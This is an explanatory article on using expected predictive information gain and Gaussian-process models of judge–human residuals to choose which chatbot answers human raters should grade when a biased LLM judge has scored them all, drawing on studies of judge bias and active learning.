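# Choosing which AI outputs human raters should grade when a biased automated judge has graded them all: selection by expected predictive information gain

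## Automated graders, human raters and the gap between them

Developers of AI systems need grades for far more outputs than people can read. Most use an automated grader, usually a large language model (LLM) that scores each output against a rubric, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Automated graders are cheap and fast, but they make systematic mistakes, so careful developers also pay human raters to grade some of the outputs and use those grades to check or correct the rest. To choose which outputs the raters grade, developers can use expected predictive information gain (EPIG), a rule from Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that ranks possible experiments by the information each should yield. EPIG favours the human grades that should most improve predictions for the outputs whose scores matter.

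Suppose a company has 10,000 answers from a chatbot that handles questions about medicines. An LLM has scored all of them from 1 to 5, and the company can pay for 200 human grades. It could choose the 200 answers at random, choose those on which the LLM seemed least certain, or concentrate on a kind of answer where it suspects problems. The best choice depends on whether the company wants to know the chatbot's average score, get a correct score for each answer, or find out where the LLM grades badly.

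Human raters cost much more than automated graders. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, paid $0.063 for 5,003 verdicts from Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and writes no text. Three ordinary LLM graders cost 29 to 325 times as much, or about $2 to $20. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, paid human raters an average of £9.95 an hour and collected 10 ratings for each sentence tested for sentiment and 15 for each tested for toxicity. Anyone can rate single sentences like these, but outputs that need an expert rater, such as a pharmacist, cost more per hour to grade.

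The judge is the cheap automated grader that scores every output. A human label is a score from a human rater, and it serves as the target even though raters disagree. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters reached 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The residual is the human label minus the judge's score for the same output. If the judge gives a 4 and the rater gives a 2, the residual is −2. The pool is the 10,000 scored answers. A slice is a group of outputs on which the judge tends to err in the same way, such as correct answers in unusual wording. The target distribution is the set of outputs on which the company wants correct scores, and it may differ from the pool. For example, if staff wrote the test questions in spring but the company cares about patients' questions in winter, the pool may hold too few questions about flu.

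Many researchers who use an automated judge don't check it against human labels. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of papers on text generation, counted 679 that used an LLM judge, of which 254 (37.4%) validated it against humans. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found a lower share in research on how well models estimate their own uncertainty. Of 67 papers, 61 used an automated judge to decide whether answers were correct, and 14 of those (23%) checked it against people.

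### Random error and shared error

Part of a judge's error changes from run to run, so the same answer might get a 4 the first time and a 3 the second. Averaging M scores of the same answer divides the variance of this part by M, but doesn't reduce the part of the error that is the same on every run.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured bias and variance in models that rank their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. If p is the probability that a model fails to score a correct solution above an incorrect one, this error splits exactly into p², the squared bias, and p(1 − p), the variance. At p = 0.5, each part is 0.25. At p = 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, because the model gets the pair wrong nearly every time. With more rounds of scoring, the variance generally fell,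 while the bias dropped at first and then levelled off. The researchers estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grows. They used small models, and stronger judges may make fewer errors overall.

Majority votes among repeated runs of one judge fail for the same reason. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested a small judge on deliberately tricky pairs of answers. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five. In that judge's model family, errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97.

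A consistent judge is not necessarily accurate. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of rubrics, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent", and then converted the scores back to the original scale. On a set of news summaries, the judge Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its own scores under an unchanged rubric but only 80.8% after the reversal. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement more than a plain rerun did in 34 of 35 combinations.

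Averaging over many outputs works much like averaging over reruns. It largely cancels errors that are too high on some answers and too low on others, so the mean of 10,000 scores can be accurate even when the individual scores are poor. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes one such judge, Grok 4.3, whose grades were well above the human expert's on some answers and well below on others, with a net error close to zero. Averaging does not remove errors that share a direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If half of 10,000 answers are correct, this judge accepts 4,500 correct answers and 1,500 incorrect ones, for an apparent accuracy of 60%. For a better system that answers 90% correctly,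 the apparent accuracy is 84%. The judge therefore overstates the weaker system's accuracy, understates the stronger one's, and shrinks a true difference of 40 points to 24. Grading a million answers would not change these figures, and the company needs human labels to estimate the two error rates.

For someone buying human labels, whether other outputs share an error matters more than whether the judge repeats it on every rerun. If the judge consistently misreads an odd abbreviation in one answer, a human label corrects only that answer's score. But suppose the judge gives low scores to every answer that sends the patient to a pharmacist before naming a dose, and the pool holds 400 such answers. If a human scores one of them two points higher than the judge did, that is a reason to expect higher human scores on the other 399. A random draw of 200 outputs from the whole pool would include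 about eight of these answers.

There is decent evidence that real judges have slices of this kind. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found that individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. The same judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, so a judge can agree well with people overall and still grade one slice badly. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested automatically written programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. The programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that human assessors had given the highest, and a few topics accounted for most of these misses. When the writer of the programs also had some human labels, the share fell below 9%. That experiment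 used the labels to build a better judge rather than to model residuals, but it does show that a few labels can correct grades on passages that no human had labelled for the purpose.

Slices can also follow features that a computer can read off the text. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges with human raters and found that the gap varied with a response's length, creativity and use of bold text, in much the same way for all six. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used 17 small judges and 1,600 summaries to study where ratings differed from the predictions of a statistical model of summary quality and rater severity. Simple features of the source and summary, such as length, vocabulary and counts of digits, partly predicted which cases were easy for people and hard for judges, but some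 of the judges' error follows no feature that anyone has thought to measure. More cases counted as hard for the judges than for people on factual consistency (74.7% against 50.8%), but fewer did on coherence (34.8% against 57.3%).

Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that they are right, so a second judge is a poor substitute for a human label. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three LLM judges had answered the 84 graded-scale cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may be due to the human raters, who had disagreed with each other on most of the cases that had several raters.

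### How biased current judges are

Current automated judges grade easy material well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff built judges by combining each of ten models with several prompts and rating scales. The judges' average scores for sentiment and toxicity differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a 1–7 scale, and the judges classified 96.5% of answers to difficult exam questions correctly. The second figure somewhat overstates their ability, because every judge was given the reference answer, and where at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, the study counted their verdict as correct.

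The choice of design made a surprising difference. Changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points, mostly for toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Changing the model shifted leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful acceptances, by up to 56.1 percentage points. The effect on accuracy scores is smaller than this figure suggests. A judge with the average error rate makes about 21 errors on the 600 answers, and turning 56% of them from wrongful rejections into wrongful acceptances would raise the system's apparent accuracy by about four points, which is still enough to reorder two close competitors.

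The best-known bias, a preference for long and elaborate answers, is much stronger in some judges than in others. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them, so that length was unrelated to quality. They then fitted a model to the verdicts of fifteen judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small and cheap model, the fit implies that the judge would pick the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 86% of the time, leaving aside any effect of presentation order. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figure is about 51%, almost no preference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones.

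The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Each frontier judge graded only one to three sets of answers, and the size of every coefficient depends on a prior assumption, because comparisons alone cannot separate quality from bias. Two of the fifteen judges favoured shorter answers. Maia Polo and colleagues found that human raters liked long responses even more than any of their six judges did. The two results are compatible because the first study measured the judges' preference for length against a count of true statements, while the second measured it against human preferences. The second comparison is the relevant one for the residual, which is defined by human labels.

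Judges built on better models are still biased. Yang and colleagues found less bias in stronger judges, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest they tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that random noise in scores shrinks as models become more capable, while the systematic offsets between judges do not. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge. The company therefore has to learn the residuals of its own judge, under its own prompt and scale, instead of subtracting a bias estimate taken from the literature. If it changes judges, it has to learn them again.

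### Prior, posterior, information and the Gaussian process

A prior is a probability distribution over what one expects before seeing the data, and a posterior is that distribution updated on the data. Suppose the company thinks the judge is equally likely to be sound on the pharmacist slice, where it would be wrong on 10% of answers, or broken there and wrong on 60%. If one human label then contradicts the judge, the probability of "broken" rises by Bayes' rule from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The chance that the judge is wrong on the next answer in the slice, which no rater has read, rises from 35% to 53%.

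Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. A 50–50 split between "sound" and "broken" has an entropy of 1 bit, and the 86–14 split that follows the contradiction has about 0.59 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity lowers the entropy of another. The label on the pharmacist answer could instead have agreed with the judge, which would have left an entropy of about 0.89 bits. Disagreement had a probability of 35% and agreement 65%, so the label leaves an average of 0.79 bits of the original 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and the state of the slice is therefore about 0.21 bits. A label from an unrelated slice would have no mutual information with that state.

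Real pools of outputs rarely come divided into slices, and a Gaussian process doesn't need them to be. It models the outputs' unknown residuals as jointly normal, with the correlation between any two depending on how similar the outputs are. Suppose each residual has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a human label, taken as exact, gives one answer a residual of −2. For a close paraphrase with a correlation of 0.8, the expected residual moves to −1.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.6. For a distant answer with a correlation of 0.1, the expected residual moves only to −0.2 and the standard deviation hardly changes. These updates depend on how similarity is measured. If the measure tracks topic while the judge's errors track length, the model will lower its estimates for answers on the same topic instead of answers of similar length.

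## Expected information gain and the choice of what to learn

The 0.21 bits that one human label is expected to provide about the pharmacist slice is an expected information gain (EIG), which is how much a new label should reduce uncertainty about a chosen quantity, on average. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, using entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. For the chatbot company, the experiment is sending one answer to a rater, and the outcome is the rater's score.

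Let ψ stand for the quantity the company wants to learn, x for an answer it could send to a rater, and y for the label the rater would give. With H for entropy, the EIG of grading x is

EIG(x) = H[ψ] − E_y H[ψ | x, y].

H[ψ] is the current uncertainty about ψ, measured as entropy. E_y averages the entropy that would remain after the rater gives a label, weighting each possible label by its current probability.

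The average is necessary because a single label can leave the company less certain than before. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the slice is sound, an entropy of 0.47 bits. A label that contradicts the judge would cut that confidence to 60% and raise the entropy to 0.97 bits. But the chance of such a label is only 15%, and a label that agrees with the judge would lower the entropy to 0.27 bits, so the expected gain is positive, at 0.09 bits. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) shows that, in general, one observed result can carry negative information, but the average over possible results is never negative, and it is zero only when the label and ψ are independent.

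The EIG equals the mutual information between ψ and the label, which gives a second way to compute it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior, p(ψ | x, y) / p(ψ), equals p(y | x, ψ) / p(y | x). The EIG is the average logarithm of this ratio, so the company can work with the entropy of the label instead of the entropy of ψ:

EIG(x) = H[y | x] − E_ψ H[y | x, ψ].

On the pharmacist slice, the judge's 35% chance of being wrong on the next answer gives an entropy of 0.93 bits. If we knew the state of the slice, the remaining entropy would be 0.47 bits for a sound slice (a 10% error rate) and 0.97 bits for a broken one (60%), for an average of 0.72. The difference between 0.93 and 0.72 is again 0.21 bits.

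### What the company might want to learn

Neither formula can rank the 10,000 answers until someone decides what ψ is, and different choices lead to different rankings.

The company might want to learn the parameters of the model that predicts human labels. In the slice example, the parameters are whether each slice is sound or broken. Suppose the pool contains another doubtful slice, made up of five answers that mix two languages, with the same 50–50 prior and the same error rates as the pharmacist slice. A label from either slice gives 0.21 bits of information about the parameters, although the pharmacist slice has 400 answers and the other has five.

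The company might instead want to predict the human label of an output drawn at random from the target distribution. A label on one pharmacist answer has 0.054 bits of mutual information with the label on another pharmacist answer, and none with labels elsewhere. If the target distribution matches the pool, 4% of target outputs are pharmacist answers, so the expected gain is 4% of 0.054, or about 0.002 bits. The expected gain from a label on a mixed-language answer is one-eightieth of that. If the target were winter traffic and pharmacist answers made up 12% of it, the expected gain from grading one would triple, while the information about the parameters would stay the same.

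A company may instead want to estimate the pool's average score. Suppose the judge inflates the scores of formal answers and deflates those of informal ones by the same unknown amount, and the pool holds equal numbers of each. A human label on a formal answer then improves the prediction for every other answer, but it provides almost no information about the average, because the corrections to the two groups cancel. For estimating the average, random selection with a correction usually works better than EIG.

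If the company wants to know which of two chatbots is better, only labels that could change the ranking matter. When both chatbots refer patients to a pharmacist equally often, and the judge underrates those answers equally for both, human labels on them improve many individual scores without changing the comparison. Researchers have developed separate methods for finding the best system.

### Information about the parameters

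EIG applied to the model's parameters, written θ, is the usual selection rule in Bayesian active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a probabilistic model guides the choice of the next label. Its common name, BALD, comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, who made it practical. Lindley's original form requires the entropy of the parameters after every possible label of every candidate. For 10,000 answers and five possible scores, that means 50,000 updates of the model, and a Gaussian process has infinitely many parameters, so their entropy is not even well defined. Houlsby and colleagues used the other form:

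BALD(x) = H[y | x] − E_θ H[y | x, θ].

Computing the score this way requires only the current posterior and the entropies of single labels. The score is high when the label has high entropy under the model's averaged prediction but low entropy under each individual setting of the parameters. This can happen only if different settings predict different labels, which is why the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

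The subtraction separates epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, the noise or real disagreement among raters that more labels can't reduce. If half of all raters find an answer's tone rude, its label has an entropy of 1 bit, more than the 0.93 bits of a pharmacist answer. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the answer with the least certain label, would therefore send the rude answer to a rater first. BALD scores the rude answer zero because every setting of the parameters predicts the same even split. Houlsby and colleagues review work in which rules without the second term repeatedly query regions of high noise.

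BALD doesn't consider which predictions the company needs. Houlsby and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a researcher may not know in advance which cases will come up or how serious each error will be. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) regard it as a flaw and construct an example in which information about the parameters grows to infinity while information about the prediction of interest falls to zero.

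In their example, a model predicts a label from a single number x. The prior for the underlying function is a Gaussian process with mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of exp(−(x − x′)²) between its values at x and x′. Each reading of the function includes noise with variance 1. The researchers want predictions for x between 0 and 1, but they take M readings at M, 2M, 3M, …, M². For M = 3, the readings are at 3, 6 and 9.

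Each reading has a variance of 2, half from the function and half from noise, and the readings are so far apart that they are almost independent. Each therefore adds about ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the function. M readings give about M/2 bits, which grows without limit as M increases. But the nearest reading is at least M − 1 away from the region of interest, so its covariance with the function there is at most exp(−(M − 1)²). This bound shrinks much faster than the number of readings grows. With M = 3, the readings give about 1.5 bits about the function and at most about 0.0001 bits about its value at any point between 0 and 1. With M = 10, they give about 5 bits about the function and practically nothing about the region of interest.

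The distant readings correspond to unusual outputs in the pool, such as replies to staff's test messages or answers in a language the chatbot doesn't support. The existing labels do little to constrain a flexible model's predictions for these outputs, so BALD ranks them highly. The problem gets worse as the pool grows, since a larger pool contains more extreme outputs, and it arises even when the pool and the target distribution are the same. Removing unusual outputs beforehand risks discarding useful ones. An answer about medicines for pets may be rare in the pool, but if it sends the owner to a pharmacist, a human label on it could help to predict the labels of the other 400 pharmacist answers. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that it is surprisingly hard to identify unrepresentative high-dimensional inputs by their probability density.

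How much a company loses by using BALD depends on its model. In a linear regression of the residual on answer length and a few other features, every label helps to estimate the same few coefficients, and better coefficients usually improve all predictions. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that, for normal linear models, the best design for learning the parameters loses relatively little information about predictions, much less than the best design for prediction loses about the parameters. BALD is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has a simple model and is unsure whether the aim is to learn the parameters or to predict. With a Gaussian process over thousands of varied answers, parameters and predictions are much less closely related.

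Ebrahimi and colleagues also proved a result that connects the two kinds of information. If the labels are independent once the parameters are known, then

I(y; θ) = I(y; y*) + I(y; θ | y*),

where I is mutual information and y* is the label that the company wants to predict. Information about a prediction can therefore never exceed information about the parameters. In the pharmacist slice, these are the 0.054 bits and the 0.21 bits. The remaining 0.16 bits concern the state of the slice but don't help with the next label. The inequality can fail if something outside the model links the labels directly, as when one tired rater grades both answers.

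### Information about predictions

The expected predictive information gain (EPIG) puts the label of a random target output in the place of ψ. Let p* be the target distribution, x* an output drawn from it and y* the human label of x*. For one candidate x, Bickford Smith and colleagues take the drop in the entropy of y* that a label on x would cause, and average it over the labels the rater might give and over the target outputs:

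EPIG(x) = E_{x*} E_y ( H[y* | x*] − H[y* | x*, x, y] ) = E_{x*} I(y; y* | x, x*).

The right-hand side is the average mutual information between the candidate's label and the label of a random target output. A candidate scores high if its label is uncertain, if that label would shift predictions for other outputs, and if those outputs are common in the target distribution. Noise in y* doesn't distort the comparison. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that the gain equals the information the parameters carry about y* now, minus the information they would still carry after x is labeled. Rater disagreement about x* is the same before and after, so it cancels.

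When labels come from a fixed list, choosing the output with the highest EPIG also minimizes the model's expected prediction error on target outputs. The error is measured by cross-entropy loss, a common score for probabilistic predictions, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. EPIG(x) equals a constant minus the expected average loss on target outputs after the model has learned the label of x. This expectation is calculated from the model's own probabilities.

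That expectation comes from the model, so it can be wrong. If the model treats pharmacist answers as unrelated, it will compute an EPIG close to zero for all of them, even if they are related. The physicist David MacKay raised this problem in 1992, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, where he derived three criteria from three choices of what to learn. All three assume that the model can represent the true relationship, and he thought this might be their main weakness.

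One of MacKay's criteria, the mean marginal information gain, was an early form of EPIG. He defined it as the average information gain about predictions on a fixed list of inputs, using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. It attracted little attention until Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) revived it under its present name in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*. Bickford Smith and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a distribution and gave estimators that work for a wide range of models.

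MacKay also considered the joint information gain, which treats all the target labels as one large unknown instead of averaging the gain over them one by one. He dismissed it because in linear regression with constant noise it ranks candidates exactly as BALD does. Kirsch and colleagues thought he dismissed it too early. The joint gain can't exceed BALD, but for an outlier unrelated to the target outputs it falls towards zero while BALD stays high. In their preliminary tests on images of handwritten digits, an approximate version of the joint gain did better than EPIG. They suspect that averaging over single target outputs misses some of a label's value in deep networks, where a label can also improve the features that the network uses for other predictions.

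### How to compute EPIG

For most models the mutual information has no exact formula, so Bickford Smith and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. Suppose the labels come from a short list, such as the scores 1 to 5. The company draws K settings of the parameters, θ₁ to θ_K, from the posterior, and M outputs from the target distribution. For a candidate x and a target output x*, it estimates the joint probability of each pair of labels as

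p̂(y, y*) = (1/K) Σᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ) p(y* | x*, θᵢ).

It also averages the two factors separately to get p̂(y) and p̂(y*). If the labels were independent, their joint probability would be the product of these two averages. The estimated mutual information is the sum of p̂(y, y*) log [p̂(y, y*) / (p̂(y) p̂(y*))] over all pairs of labels. The estimate of EPIG is the average of that sum over the M target outputs.

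In the pharmacist slice, the chance that human labels contradict the judge on two given answers is 18.5%, the average of 0.6² and 0.1². If the labels were independent, it would be 0.35², or 12.3%. The difference comes entirely from uncertainty about the slice, which affects both answers. The 0.054 bits measures how far the probabilities of all four combinations of agreement and contradiction depart from independence.

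The computation for one candidate is proportional to M times K. With 250 target outputs and 100 settings of the parameters, each candidate takes 25,000 combinations and the whole pool takes 250 million, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. When labels come from a list, BALD needs less computation, proportional to K alone. A method that Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001 has nearly the same goal as EPIG but needs far more computation, because it retrains the model on each possible label of each candidate. EPIG avoids retraining by using the K settings to calculate which labels tend to go together. If the labels are continuous, the company can draw pairs of labels from the model instead of listing them, and that estimate also converges as K and M grow.

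K should not be too small. Estimated mutual information is never negative, so sampling noise pushes it upwards, and the excess doesn't cancel when the company averages over target outputs. If every slice were as uncertain as the pharmacist slice, two unrelated answers would appear to share about 0.0005 bits at K = 100. This excess is a quarter of a pharmacist answer's true EPIG and about 20 times a mixed-language answer's. At K = 5,000, which Bickford Smith and colleagues used in their simulations, it falls to about 0.00001 bits.

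The company also needs a source of target outputs. It can draw them from the pool if the pool is a fair sample of the outputs it cares about, and it may have to do so anyway if it has no better source. Sometimes it has the right outputs but can't show them to raters, for instance because they come from real patients' private conversations. It can still use them as target outputs and select answers for grading only from the pool, because EPIG doesn't require human labels on target outputs.

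A company may also know how common each label is in the target distribution without having any outputs from it. Suppose the model predicts that raters would call 10% of the pool unsafe, but the company estimates from complaints that only 2% of answers in real use are unsafe. Bickford Smith and colleagues draw target outputs from the pool with adjusted weights. An answer that is certainly unsafe gets a weight of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, and one that is certainly safe gets 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. These weights are correct only if the unsafe answers in the pool resemble those in real use, and likewise for the safe ones.

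### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian process, EPIG has an exact formula. A normal distribution with variance V has an entropy of ½ log(2πeV). If ρ is the correlation between the candidate's label and the target's label, learning the candidate's label multiplies the variance of the target's label by 1 − ρ². The drop in entropy is therefore −½ log(1 − ρ²), and

EPIG(x) = E_{x*} [ −½ log(1 − ρ(x, x*)²) ].

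The gain is in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and it does not depend on the sign of ρ. It is 0.74 bits for the close paraphrase, which has a correlation of 0.8, and 0.007 bits for the distant answer, which has a correlation of 0.1. The first gain is about a hundred times the second, so strong correlations with a few target outputs can outweigh weak correlations with many.

The correlation has to take account of the labels that the company already holds. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026), which uses the same formula, writes the updated covariance as

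cov(x*, x) = k(x*, x) − k(x*, X)(K + αI)⁻¹k(X, x).

Here k is the prior covariance, X is the set of outputs with human labels, K is the matrix of prior covariances among them, I is the identity matrix and α is the variance of the label noise. The subtracted term is the covariance that the existing labels already explain. After raters have graded several pharmacist answers, little covariance remains within that slice, and other answers move up the ranking.

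Noise lowers the correlations too. If rater noise has the same variance as the residuals, a correlation of 0.8 between two residuals becomes 0.4 between the two labels, and the gain falls from 0.74 to 0.13 bits.

Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* that, in the Gaussian case, the variance remaining after a label depends on which output the rater graded but not on the score the rater gave. There is therefore no need to average over possible scores, and a company with a fixed model could choose all 200 answers before the first label arrived.

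But the model is rarely fixed, because its similarity measure is partly a guess. EPIG computed under one guess doesn't favor labels that would test that guess. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore add a BALD term for the hyperparameters, the settings that control how quickly similarity fades along each feature. They weight this term by how much information the hyperparameters carry about the target labels. In their experiments on choosing a first batch of measurements, the combined rule led to better predictions than standard methods did.

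An older rule related to EPIG selects the output that leaves the lowest average variance over the target distribution. The two rules can disagree because EPIG measures proportional reductions. Cutting a variance from 4 to 2 and cutting one from 0.04 to 0.02 both gain half a bit, although the first removes a hundred times as much variance. The rules disagree less when the target is the noisy label. If rater noise has a variance of 1, the label variances fall from 5 to 3 and from 1.04 to 1.02, for gains of 0.37 and 0.014 bits. A company that judges its corrected scores by squared error may still prefer the variance rule, since it targets squared error directly.

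### Experiments with EPIG

Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared EPIG, BALD and random selection on an artificial problem with two classes and two-dimensional inputs. The pool held 100,000 inputs, and the model was a Gaussian process that started with two labelled examples of each class. Each rule chose inputs to label one at a time, up to a total of 50 labels, and they repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds. BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing inputs at the edges of the space, and its accuracy fell further as the pool grew. EPIG performed well with the large pool. The design favoured EPIG, since the inputs came from a distribution that produces many extreme values and the rule could sample from the true target distribution.

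They then used three standard datasets from the University of California, Irvine repository: telescope readings in two classes, satellite images in six and speech recordings in eleven. They allowed 300 labels and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They tested a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, and a small neural network whose predictions vary because it switches off random units on each run. Neither model has a true posterior, so the researchers treated each tree, or each of 100 runs of the network, as one setting of the parameters. EPIG clearly beat BALD in some of the six combinations of dataset and model and matched it in the others.

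The last tests used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, in three versions:

| Version | Pool | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | All ten digits equally common | Same as the pool |
| Unbalanced | Each of the digits 5 to 9 ten times as common as each of 0 to 4 | All ten digits equally common |
| Redundant | All ten digits equally common | Only 1s and 7s, in equal shares |

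EPIG outperformed both BALD and random selection on all three versions. Its lead over BALD was largest on the redundant version, where 80% of the pool showed digits that didn't matter for the task. More surprisingly, EPIG kept most of its performance when the researchers withheld the target distribution and drew target inputs from the pool instead. This suggests EPIG may still help a company that only roughly knows its target distribution, though the evidence comes from a single collection of images.

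These 2023 results all come from small classifiers. The labels were essentially exact, whereas human raters disagree, and the models started from a few labelled examples rather than from a judge's scores on the whole pool. The main comparison was with BALD, which random selection sometimes beats. Kirsch and colleagues had already described two situations in which EPIG should do no better than BALD. In the first, the task depends mostly on general features, so labels from outside the target distribution teach the model as much as labels from inside it. In the second, the model's design fits the task so closely that nearly all its parameters matter for the predictions.

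Later researchers used EPIG as a standard baseline and adapted it to other goals. *ALINE* (2025), a method that trains one network to choose data and draw conclusions from them, includes EPIG among four common selection rules, alongside uncertainty sampling and variance reduction. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts EPIG to learn the effect of a treatment rather than a label. Nobody can observe this effect directly because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't.

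The newest version of EPIG drops the posterior over parameters. In *When, Where, How*, Frey (2026) applied EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many artificial tables. Such a model learns a new task from a few labelled rows in its input, without retraining. To estimate how informative a candidate row's label would be, Frey adds the row to the input with each possible label in turn and compares the resulting predictions for the target rows. Frey calls the method EPIC and tested it on 20 datasets with ten random seeds each, acquiring labels in batches of ten up to 100, or up to half the pool on the smallest datasets.

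At the full budget, EPIC had the highest average Cohen's κ of the ten rules, 0.578. Cohen's κ measures accuracy, corrected for lucky guesses, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Random selection scored about 0.04 lower, and on the typical dataset EPIC needed only 63% of the labels to match what random selection achieved with all of them. The best diversity-based rule, which picks varied rows from the uncertain ones, scored 0.549. EPIC beat it on 15 of the 20 datasets, but the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.064).

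The diversity rule led clearly for the first 40 labels, and EPIG overtook it only at about 60. EPIG relies on the model's own predictions, which are poor when there are very few labels. Frey also found that a much simpler rule did about as well as EPIG in roughly an eighth of the computing time. This rule finds the target rows on which the model is least certain and requests a label for the pool row nearest to each. Much of EPIG's benefit may therefore come from focusing on the target distribution rather than from calculating information exactly.

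If a company can collect 200 human grades, an early phase of 60 would use 30% of them. A good automated judge might shorten this phase, because the model would start with an estimate for every answer, based on the judge's grades, instead of only a handful of human-graded answers. No published experiment has tested this, and the benefit would depend on how well the model represents the judge's errors.

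## Modelling the gap between judge and human, with the judge as the prior

Engineers face a similar problem when a computer simulation stands in for a physical experiment. The simulation is cheap to run but leaves out some of the physics, so its errors follow a pattern. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, modelled each measurement as the simulator's output plus a discrepancy, an unknown function that the measurements gradually reveal:

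measurement(x) = simulator(x) + discrepancy(x) + noise.

Here x stands for the conditions of the experiment, such as the height from which someone drops a ball. The discrepancy has a Gaussian process prior, so a measurement at one height also corrects the simulator's output at similar heights. Kennedy and O'Hagan applied the method to data from a release of radiation at Tomsk. They estimated their simulators' unknown settings together with the discrepancy. For a fast simulator, the textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* describes an easier method, which subtracts the simulator's output from each measurement and fits the Gaussian process to the differences. Its example uses 63 timings of falling wiffle balls, three from each of 21 heights.

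The chatbot company can use this easier method because the judge has already scored all 10,000 answers. The judge replaces the simulator, human labels replace the measurements, and the residual is the discrepancy plus noise. The analogy is weakest where it assumes that similar inputs produce similar errors. There are good physical reasons to expect this at similar heights, but a judge may not make similar errors on similar texts.

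In *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, Zhu and Hainy (2026) choose physical experiments under the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. They score each candidate by the mutual information between its result and the results at a whole set of target conditions. This is the joint gain that MacKay dismissed, whereas EPIG averages the gain over single targets. The highest-scoring experiments often did not lead to the best predictions, so Zhu and Hainy multiply the score by a measure of how sharply the predicted response bends near the candidate. This improved predictions in their test problems, but those had one to three input dimensions, far fewer than any useful description of a text would have.

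### Numerical scores

Let j(x) be the judge's score for answer x and y(x) the human label. If the company can sort its answers into slices, a simple model is

y(x) = j(x) + b(slice of x) + d(x) + ε.

The slice offset b is the error that all answers in a slice share, the deviation d is specific to one answer, and ε is rater noise. All three have normal priors with mean 0, so the judge's score is the prior mean of each answer's human score. The company still has to supply the variances, which determine how far one label moves the estimates for other answers.

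Suppose the variances are 1 for the offset, 0.5 for the deviation and 0.5 for the noise, and a rater scores one pharmacist answer two points higher than the judge did. The offset accounts for half of the total variance, so the estimates for the other 399 pharmacist answers rise by one point. The estimate for the graded answer rises by 1.5 points, because its own deviation may explain part of the gap. After four labels that average two points above the judge's scores, the estimates for the ungraded answers are 1.6 points higher than at the start.

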